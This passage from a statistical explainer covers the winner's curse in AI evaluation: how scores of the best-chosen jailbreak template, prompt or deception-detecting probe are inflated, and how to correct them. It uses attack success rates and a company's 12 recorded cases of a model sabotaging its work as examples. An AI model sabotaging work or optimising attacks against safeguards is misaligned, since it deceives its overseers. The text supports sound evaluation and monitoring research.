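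A team that makes a broader claim has to test it more broadly. To show that an attack works on language models in general, the team has to try it on models that it didn't use in the search. To show that a probe detects deception in general, it has to test the probe on kinds of deception that it didn't use to choose the probe. A claim about real harm needs a different judge, preferably a person. MLCommons had used Qwen to help choose the attack settings, so its Qwen results confirmed those settings on new prompts but not on a new target.

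Scores in these wider tests often fall because of distribution shift. If the team first confirms the winner on new requests from the original source and then runs the wider test, it can tell how much of the total drop came from selection and how much from distribution shift.

Related items have to stay on the same side of the split. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. These provide only 30 independent cases for estimating how well a classifier will do on a new person. If recordings from the same person are on both sides, the classifier can score well by recognising the person. Repeating the random split many times only makes the wrong estimate look more stable. In alignment research, the equivalent of a person might be a request with all its paraphrases and translations, or a scenario with all the transcripts it produced.

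Related items also make the confirmation less precise. Suppose the 200 confirmation requests are really 50 ideas, each in four wordings, and results for wordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.8. The Kish effective size was a poor guide to inflation, but it works here because an ASR is an average. It gives 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent requests per idea, and 59 in total. The ASR then has a margin of error of about ±12.5 points, compared with ±7 for 200 unrelated requests.

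### How many requests to keep for confirmation

If a team confirms its template on 50 requests and measures an ASR of 40%, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 54%, which still includes the inflated 53%. With 200 requests, the interval is about 33% to 47%, so the team can reject the original figure.

The usual formula for these margins doesn't work when the attack success rate is near zero. If a defence stops all 50 confirmation attacks, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a defence that lets through 5.8% of attacks would also stop all 50 one time in 20. With 200 attacks, the corresponding rate is 1.5%.

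A team with a fixed number of requests has to decide how many to use for choosing. The next table assumes 250 requests and 20 templates whose true ASRs vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The team tests all the templates on the same selection requests, and the templates' errors have a correlation of 0.8.

| Requests for choosing | Requests for confirming | Tests in total | Winner's average true ASR | Margin of error |
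|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 225 | 725 | 47.0% | ±6.5 points |
| 50 | 200 | 1,200 | 47.9% | ±6.9 points |
| 125 | 125 | 2,625 | 48.7% | ±8.8 points |
| 200 | 50 | 4,050 | 48.9% | ±13.9 points |

Moving 150 requests from confirming to choosing improves the winner by only one point but doubles the margin of error. It also more than triples the number of tests, because each request used for choosing is tested with 20 templates and each request used for confirming is tested with one. As with the probe layers, a small set is enough for choosing because the templates share most of their error. If their errors were independent, the winner would improve by about two points. A team that mainly wants the strongest attack, and cares less about measuring its ASR precisely, might reasonably use more requests for choosing.

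Confirmation also took few tests in the rewriting loops that Hu and Tang studied. They checked two instructions on 64 unused items, which took 128 tests, a tenth as many as the loop had used to score rewrites on 16 selection items. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items.

### Using every item for both purposes

When data are scarce, *cross-fitting* lets each item help with both choosing and scoring, though never for the same candidate choice. With 100 requests and 20 templates, it works like this:

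1. Divide the requests into halves, A and B.
2. Choose the best template on A and score it on B.
3. Choose the best template on B and score it on A.
4. Average the two scores.

Suppose template 7 does best on A and scores 44% on B, while template 12 does best on B and scores 38% on A. The average, 41%, is an unbiased estimate of the ASR the team can expect from picking the best of 20 templates on 50 requests and then using it on new requests. It isn't the ASR of either template.

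The average tends to be too high when both halves select the same template. If both select template 7, the average is that template's ASR on all 100 requests, and template 7 was probably lucky on both halves because it won on both. The average is still unbiased over all the ways the split and search could turn out.

*Nested cross-validation* applies the same idea to candidates that need training, such as probes. Suppose a researcher has 200 labelled responses and wants to choose among 32 layers:

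1. Divide the responses into five groups of 40 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 160 into five groups of 32. For each layer, train a probe on four of these groups and score it on the fifth, until every group has had its turn. Choose the layer with the best average score.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all 160 responses and score it on the 40 set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other groups of 40 set aside, and average the five final scores.

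The procedure trains 5 × (5 × 32 + 1) = 805 probes. Ordinary cross-validation would train 160 and pick the best layer, but that layer's cross-validation score would be inflated. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls it a common mistake to report this score as the error of the whole procedure, and recommends the double loop. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Varma and Simon found in 2006 that the double loop gives an "almost unbiased estimate of the true error". Some bias remains partly because each probe scored in the outer loop learns from 160 responses, while the final probe can learn from 200.

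*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) points out that the five rounds may choose different layers. Suppose four rounds choose layers with a true AUROC of 0.85 and one chooses a layer with 0.70. The average is 0.82, but the researcher's final probe is more likely to have an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.70 than 0.82. The average is the right number for a paper that proposes a way of building probes. A company about to install one probe as a safety monitor needs that probe's own score, measured on data used for neither its training nor its selection. Kantamneni and colleagues' "quiver of arrows" comparison also measured a procedure rather than a single probe, since a different probe could win on each task.

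According to the 2018 paper on nested cross-validation, the method is excessive in most cases where someone only wants to select a classifier. It can still be used for reporting, because ordinary cross-validation can pick a good layer even though it overstates that layer's score. Baygin and colleagues add that nesting helps little when the researcher fixed the whole design in advance and has a large untouched test set.

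The spread of the five final scores is not a proper margin of error either, because the probes share most of their training data. *Cross-validation* (2021) describes a different algorithm, also called nested cross-validation, that estimates how far off a cross-validation score is likely to be.

### SIREN and the score of a mixture

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN for reporting results after a program has searched for good prompts. It starts when the search has ended and uses items that the search never saw:

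1. Freeze a shortlist of the prompts that the search produced.
2. Split the new items in half at random and score every prompt on the first half.
3. Give each prompt a weight proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. This is a *softmax*, which gives higher-scoring prompts more weight without excluding the others.
4. Multiply the weights by the prompts' scores on the second half and add up the results.
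5. Repeat with nine more random splits and average the ten totals.

To compute the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each item contributed to the estimate through both the weights and the final scores. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and records how much the total varies. This item-level *bootstrap* is fast because it doesn't rerun the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. The two subjects, 11 models, two search programs and four budgets gave 176 combinations, each with its own reference value. The best prompt's score on all the new items averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search program. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. SIREN also matched the reference on whether the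 search had improved on the default prompt in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the best prompt's score.

However, the reference was the score of SIREN's own weighted mixture of prompts. The experiments used τ = 1, and scores run from 0 to 1, so a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only exp(0.1) = 1.105 times the other's weight. If one of ten prompts has a true accuracy of 50% and the other nine have 40%, the best gets 10.9% of the weight and the others get 9.9% each, so the mixture's accuracy is 41.1%. A team that used the best prompt would get 50%, but an accurate report of that figure would be judged almost 9 points too high against this reference.

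This happened in the mathematics test. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, with the smallest budget and a random search, SIREN gave a score of 21.3%. Zhang and colleagues also chose the single best prompt on one half of the items and scored it on the other half, which gave 32.3% over ten splits. The default prompt scored 32.5%. Someone reading the SIREN figure would conclude that the search had lowered the score by 11 points, although the prompt the team would use was about as good as the default.

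Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation errors with differences between the rules. They then compared each method with its own target. The average absolute error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of reference. But this second analysis treats the observed table of results as the entire population of questions, so it counts any luck in that table as real ability and can't show how inflated the best prompt's score was.

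They also measured the gap between the mixture and the single prompt that the search returned, using one model on law questions. The mixture scored 0.35 points lower in one experiment and 0.80 lower in another, so the two scores can be close. But the 11-point gap in mathematics shows that the size of the gap depends on the shortlist, because several bad prompts will lower the mixture's score.

A simulation gives better evidence for SIREN, because all the simulated candidates were equally good, so the mixture had the same true score as the winner. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's interval.

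Zhang and colleagues use a softmax because their confidence interval requires weights that change smoothly. When they instead chose a single winner in each split, coverage of the 95% intervals fell as low as 89.8% if two candidates were nearly tied. A lower temperature is a compromise. At τ = 0.1, which they used in the simulations, a 10-point lead multiplies a candidate's weight by 2.7. A team that will use only one prompt seems better off with a slightly too narrow interval around the right quantity than an accurate interval around a mixture it won't use.

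### Written plans and sealed test sets

A team that splits its data could still analyze the confirmation results in several ways, for example with three different judges or two ways of counting partial answers, and report the most striking result. *Pre-registration* guards against this. Before collecting the data, the team writes down its hypotheses, judge, sample size and exclusion rules, ideally in a public registry that records the date.

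Hu and Tang checked an exploratory result in a separate, planned study. In the exploratory runs, the instructions for sorting bank messages got worse when they were repeatedly rewritten using a small selection set, but this result came from three runs and could have been chance. For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run, and archived the analysis program ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. Only four of the eight runs with this kind of rewriting ended worse than they started, and the average loss was 0.6 points. Without the planned study, the exploratory result might have been accepted as established.

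They departed from the plan in places and listed the changes. In one later experiment, they added four runs after seeing the results of the first four and labelled the combined statistics exploratory. A plan can't prevent such decisions, but readers can see which results came from them.

With a *sealed test set*, an outside organisation keeps the confirmation data and runs the final test, so the team can't take a second look or quietly drop failures. But secrecy doesn't prevent the winner's curse if the organisation tests many submissions and publishes only the best score.

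### Whether splitting wastes scarce data

Some researchers object that splitting the data leaves them with a worse winner and a noisier score, and they are partly right. Suppose a team has the same varied templates as in the budget table but only 100 requests. If it uses all 100 for both choosing and scoring, the winner's ASR will be about 1.6 points too high on average, with a typical error of 5.1 points. If it splits the requests in half, the bias disappears but the typical error rises to 7.1 points, so the biased score is usually closer to the truth here.

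But the team can't count on being in that situation. If the templates were equally good and their errors independent, the unsplit score would be 9 points too high on average, with a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 6.9 after splitting. Bias also does more harm than noise when people combine results, because random errors tend to cancel out across many studies while inflation remains.

Researchers can often avoid the dilemma by collecting more data. Writing another 100 harmful requests is much less work than developing 20 attack templates, and only the winning template needs testing on them. Researchers can also retrain the final probe on all the data after confirming an earlier version, as long as they don't report the old score as the new probe's. The objection is strongest when nobody can produce more examples. A company with 12 recorded cases of a model sabotaging its work would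 learn very little about a detector from testing it on six of them.

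## Statistical corrections when no fresh data are left

When a team has used up its requests, or nobody can produce more examples, as with the 12 recorded cases of sabotage, the team can still use the scores that decided the winner to estimate how much of the winning score was luck. Suppose the best of the 20 templates scored 53% on the 50 requests and every template has a true ASR of 40%, though the team doesn't know this. The errors are independent unless stated otherwise.

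### A lower bound that allows for every template

The most cautious correction replaces the score with a lower bound. Over many repetitions, a 95% lower bound falls below the true value 95% of the time. For a template chosen in advance, it is the score minus 1.645 standard errors. The winner's standard error, calculated from its own score, is 7.1 points, so the bound is about 41%.

That bound wrongly rules out the true ASR of 40%. The highest of 20 independent scores is more than 1.645 standard errors too high 64% of the time, so the bound fails that often instead of the intended 5%.

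The *Bonferroni* correction divides the permitted 5% error rate among the 20 templates, giving each 0.25%. The team then subtracts 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645, which lowers the bound to about 33%. The chance that any of the 20 bounds is too high is now at most 5%, so the same limit applies to the winner's bound, whichever template wins. The correction works for any correlation between the templates, and the team needs only the winner's score, the number of requests and the number of templates.

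With very small samples, exact probabilities should replace the standard error. Suppose the company tries 20 detectors on its 12 sabotage cases and the best one catches all 12. A detector with a true detection rate of 61% would do that 0.25% of the time, so the Bonferroni bound is 61%. For a detector chosen in advance, the bound would be 78%. If the company instead used six cases to choose a detector, and that detector caught the other six, the bound would also be 61%. The correction lets the company use all 12 cases to choose a detector, and with fewer than 20 detectors it also gives a higher bound than the split.

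Bonferroni is too strict when the candidates are similar. A *bootstrap of the maximum* uses their correlation to find a smaller multiplier:

1. Draw 50 requests at random from the original 50, with replacement, keeping all 20 results for each request together.
2. For each template, subtract its original score from its score on the new sample, and divide by its standard error.
3. Record the largest of the 20 numbers.
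4. Repeat this several thousand times, and find the value that only 5% of the recorded numbers exceed.

If the correlation between errors is 0.8, this value is about 2.36, and a winner with 53% has a lower bound of about 36%. If the errors are independent, the value is about 2.8, so the team gains almost nothing over Bonferroni.

The gain can be modest even for real models that make similar mistakes. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compared ways of showing that one language model is better than another, using three quarters of the questions in a large multiple-choice exam. Among the top twenty models, the Romano–Wolf method, which uses the distribution of the maximum, detected 54% of the true differences, compared with 51% for Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni.

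### Shrinking the winner towards the average

A lower bound is deliberately pessimistic, so a team that wants a best guess can use *shrinkage* instead, which keeps only the share of the winner's lead over the average that is expected to be real. That share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the templates' true ASRs and e is the standard error of a measured ASR. If s is 5 points, the share is 34%. The winner is 13 points above the average of 40%, so its estimated ASR is 40 + 0.34 × 13, or about 44%.

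The number of templates doesn't appear in this formula. If the team knows how true ASRs vary, its best guess at the true ASR of a template that scored 53% is the same whether that template ranked first or fifth.

In practice, the team has to estimate s, which it does by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the 20 scores and taking the square root. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, the calculation is 73 − 48 = 25, so s is 5 points. If the errors are correlated, the team subtracts only (1 − r)e², because the shared error doesn't spread the scores apart, and uses the same quantity in place of e² in the real share. Shrinkage can't remove the shared error, because it moves the average and the winner together.

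Twenty scores give only a rough estimate of s. If their standard deviation were 7 points, the winner's estimated ASR would be 40.3%, and if it were 10 points, the estimate would be 46.8%. When s is really 5 points, the scores' standard deviation will be 7 or lower about one time in seven, and 10 or higher about as often. Sometimes the observed variance is smaller than the error variance, which makes the estimate of s² negative. The usual remedy is to set that estimate to zero, which gives every template the same estimated ASR.

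Shrinkage also goes wrong when the true ASRs don't follow a bell curve. Suppose 19 templates have a true ASR of 40% and one has a true ASR of 60%. Even with the correct value of s, the formula would shrink a score of 60% for the stronger template to about 47%, and a safety team would underestimate the most effective attack.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found this problem in simulations based on economic data. In each of the 50 largest US commuting areas, they selected the neighbourhoods where children from poorer families went on to earn the most. Shrinkage with a normal distribution reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it. Depending on the area, the shrinkage intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, and they tended to do worse where the normal distribution fit less well.

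### Allowing for the fact that this template won

*Conditional inference* needs no assumption about how the true ASRs vary. It measures how surprising the winner's score is, given that the template won. Suppose the winner scored 53% and the runner-up 50%. A template with a true ASR of 40% has only about a 3% chance of scoring 53% or more, so the score would be evidence of a higher true ASR if the template had been chosen in advance. But the winner was chosen because it scored above 50%, which a template with a true ASR of 40% does about 7.5% of the time. When it does, it reaches 53% about 41% of the time, so the winner's score is little evidence that its true ASR is above 40%.

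The team can turn this reasoning into an estimate by finding the true ASR at which a template that clears 50% would reach 53% exactly half the time, which is about 43.5%. This estimate is *median-unbiased*, meaning that it is equally likely to be too high or too low, however good the other templates are.

The lower bound is the true ASR at which a template that clears 50% would have only a 5% chance of reaching 53%. It is about 3%, so the team learns almost nothing from it. A template that only just beat the runner-up might have a true ASR of 45%, 30% or 10%. In each case, if it cleared 50%, it would probably score close to 50%, so the score can't distinguish well between these rates.

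The result therefore depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Estimate for the winner | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52.7% | 39% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 3% |
| 52% | 19% | below zero |

The formula has no finite answer when templates tie for first place, and such ties are common when 20 templates are each scored by their number of successes out of 50.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple version of the rule. At the 5% level, the conditional test rejects a proposed true ASR only if the winner's p-value is less than a twentieth of the next smallest. The Bonferroni correction instead compares the winner's p-value with a fixed limit, here 0.0025. The conditional test can do better only when some of the other candidates are clearly below the proposed value.

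In the neighbourhood study, the intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide without a correction and 21.46 with the conditional one. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a *hybrid* as the default. It first calculates a 99.5% simultaneous interval, which covers every candidate at once, as Bonferroni does. It then applies conditional inference, assuming the true value lies inside that interval and using the remaining 4.5 percentage points of the permitted 5% error. The hybrid interval can never be wider than the 99.5% interval, and it averaged 3.58 points in the neighbourhood study.

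For the template with a runner-up at 50%, the two-sided conditional interval runs from below zero to about 65%. The hybrid interval runs from about 27% to 66%, and the 95% Bonferroni interval from about 32% to 74%. The hybrid interval is the narrowest, but its lower limit is below Bonferroni's, so a team that needs only a lower bound is better off with Bonferroni when the runner-up scores close to the winner.

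The hybrid also gives a weaker guarantee than conditional inference. Its interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over all the templates that might have won, while the conditional interval does so for each possible winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out another small drawback, which is that the hybrid always uses part of its error rate on the first step and so never quite returns to the ordinary interval, even when one candidate is far ahead.

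That drawback was negligible in an American job-training trial that Andrews and colleagues re-examined. The programme ran at 13 sites, and only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. Researchers later tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 other sites and measured an average change of −$1,135. The winner's curse seems an obvious explanation, and in simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimated effect was typically almost $2,000 too high.

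But San Jose's actual lead was so large that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The second study's disappointing result fell outside the range of the corrected forecasts, so the programme must really have worked less well at the new sites, perhaps because they lacked San Jose's connections with local employers.

### Repeating the search on resampled data

If the team recorded whether each template succeeded on each request, it can also estimate the inflation by repeating the selection on resampled requests. In the ordinary bootstrap, the team draws 50 requests with replacement, finds the template that does best on them, and subtracts that template's score on the original requests from its score on the resampled ones. The average difference over many draws is the estimated inflation.

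For the 20 equally good templates, the bootstrap estimates the inflation at about 9 points on average, while the true inflation is 12.9. The estimate is too low because the bootstrap treats the original scores as true ASRs. Differences that arose purely by chance therefore count as real in the resamples, which makes the selection look less noisy than it was.

Xu and colleagues reduce this error by drawing fewer requests, about N^0.9 for a test with N items, or 33 out of 50. The smaller draw adds noise, which makes the original differences matter less. They then multiply the result by √(33/50) to return to the noise level of the full test. The estimated inflation rises to about 10 points, and the winner's corrected ASR is about 43%.

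Another method splits the 50 requests in half many times. Each time, the team picks the best of the 20 templates on one half and records how much its score drops on the other. The drop averages 18.2 points. Halving the test makes the inflation √2 times as large, so the team divides by √2 and gets 12.9 points. The team keeps the original winner and uses the splits only to estimate its inflation.

Xu and colleagues compared these methods on 100 simulated leaderboards, modelled on 173 entries in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Because they had set the true scores themselves, they could measure the error, in percentage points, that each correction left in the winner's score.

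| Correction | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with fewer items | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated splitting removed nearly all the bias, but its corrections varied more from one leaderboard to the next, so its typical error was slightly larger than that of the bootstrap with fewer items. Shrinkage did little, probably because the entries ranged from very weak to very strong, which made the estimated real spread large even though the top entries were close together. Shrinking towards the average of the strongest entries might have worked better.

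On real leaderboards split in half, the bootstrap with fewer items reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It was less reliable on small tests. For the 50 instruction-following tasks in LiveBench, it subtracted 4.6 points, but the winner's score fell by 7.8.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two joint leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

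Cross-validation has its own version of the bootstrap. As *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) explains, nested cross-validation is expensive because it has to rerun the whole search in every outer round. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, avoid this by reusing predictions. For a choice among 32 probe layers, their method works as follows:

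1. Run ordinary cross-validation once, and save every layer's prediction for each response, made by a probe that hadn't trained on it.
2. Draw responses at random with replacement, and find the layer that does best on them.
3. Score that layer on the responses that weren't drawn, which are about 37% of the total.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores.

In the earlier example with 200 responses, this method requires training 160 probes instead of 805. In tests by Tsamardinos and colleagues, it corrected the bias about as well as nested cross-validation.

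The average describes the selection procedure, because different layers win in different draws. It also tends to be slightly too low, because repeated responses make each choice noisier than the original choice. With 20 templates and s = 5 points, steps 2 to 4 would give a result about one point below the winner's average true ASR.

### When the candidates are nearly copies of each other

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* tested six ways of reporting the score of the best of many prompts. It used four tables recording which answers were right or wrong, covering three text-classification tasks and two small language models. It sampled different numbers of prompts and items from these tables and measured how far the winning prompt's score exceeded its accuracy on other items. With 100 prompts tested on 100 items, this gap reached 8.8 percentage points on one task.

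The six methods were reporting the raw score, splitting the items once, cross-fitting, bootstrapping, and two versions of subtracting an upper limit on the winner's expected luck, one based on the actual number of prompts and the other on the effective number. Subtracting the limit based on the actual number was worse than making no correction, because it removed far too much. No other method had a lower mean squared error than subtracting the limit based on the effective number.

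The abstract also says that correlation between prompts makes the inflation larger than it would be for independent ones. This is backwards, because shared errors can't put one prompt ahead of another. The claim also conflicts with the paper's own estimate that 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Yang and Chen (2026) prove in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that more correlation never makes a large lead by luck more likely when candidates are equally good and their errors are normally distributed.

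The inflation of 8.8 points is also hard to reconcile with an effective number of 3.5. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so 3.5 independent prompts should produce less than 5 points of inflation. It would take about 16 independent prompts to reach 8.8. The paper may define the effective number differently, so other teams shouldn't put its counts directly into the formula e × m(K).

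Prompts written by a language model were much more alike than hand-written prompts or paraphrases, and each added only about a tenth to a third as much effective variety. A team that asks a model for 100 attack templates may therefore have far fewer distinct templates than it thinks.

The team also has to measure the correlation on the score it used for ranking. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and ranked them by the average of two exams, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The versions' answers had a typical correlation of 0.90 across all the questions, but the errors in their final scores had a correlation of only 0.46, because the small exam counted for half the score and produced 91% of its sampling variance. The same can happen when a safety benchmark averages a large category of requests with a small one.

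### Which candidates could really be the best

Even with a corrected score, the team doesn't know whether it chose the best template. *Multiple comparisons with the best* lists every template that could plausibly be best. It removes a template only if another one beats it by more than chance could explain, after allowing for all the comparisons. The team finds the required margin by resampling the requests, using the same resample for every template. The list contains the true best template at least 95% of the time.

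For the 20 templates with independent errors, the margin is about 26 points, so every template that scored above 27% would stay on the list. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to about 11 points, because subtracting one score from another cancels the shared error.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applied the method to simulated results modelled on six tasks from a public leaderboard of language models. The top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% lists contained 8 to 35 models.

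These figures do not necessarily mean that the chosen model is a poor choice. If 35 models were equally good except that one had a negligible advantage, that one would come first only about 3% of the time, but any of the others would be almost as good. The figures do undermine claims that a particular model is the best. The method also does not correct the winner's score, so a team that wants to publish the score still needs one of the other corrections.

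### What a team can correct from its records

The choice of method depends largely on what the team saved during the search.

| What the team saved | What it can calculate |
|---|---|
| Every candidate's result on every item | Bootstrap and splitting corrections, a lower bound that uses the correlation, and a list of plausible best candidates |
| Every candidate's total score | Shrinkage, and conditional or hybrid intervals if the errors are independent |
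| The winner's score and the number of candidates | A Bonferroni lower bound |
| Only the winner's score | How many candidates a claim could survive |

If the team has the full table, repeated splitting and the bootstrap with fewer items are sensible choices for an estimate, and the bootstrap of the maximum is a sensible choice for a lower bound. SIREN can't be used here because it needs items that the search never saw. If the team has only total scores, it can't measure the correlation between errors, so shrinkage and the conditional methods depend on a guess about that correlation.

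None of these corrections accounts for adaptive reuse. If the team rewrote its templates after reading the failures, different results would have led to different templates, which resampling the saved table can't reproduce. The inflation may then be much larger than these methods estimate.

When nobody recorded the number of candidates, the team can only work backwards and calculate how many would make its claim fail. For a winning template that scored 53% on 50 requests, the claim that the true ASR is above 40% fails the Bonferroni test if the team tried even two templates, while the claim that it is above 25% passes even if the team tried more than 1,000.

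Companies on public leaderboards may have tested versions of a model that they never published. Yang and Chen calculate how many of these hidden versions there could be before a model's lead is no longer statistically convincing, given the lowest correlation between any two versions. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model from another provider were too small to be convincing even assuming no hidden versions.

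One exception was the top model's lead. If every pair of hidden versions had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead would remain convincing with up to about 15 versions. Singh and colleagues found that one company had privately tested 27 versions on another leaderboard. With that many, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69 for the lead to remain convincing, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimates. Outsiders can't check the correlation because they don't have the hidden versions' scores or any record of how many versions there were.
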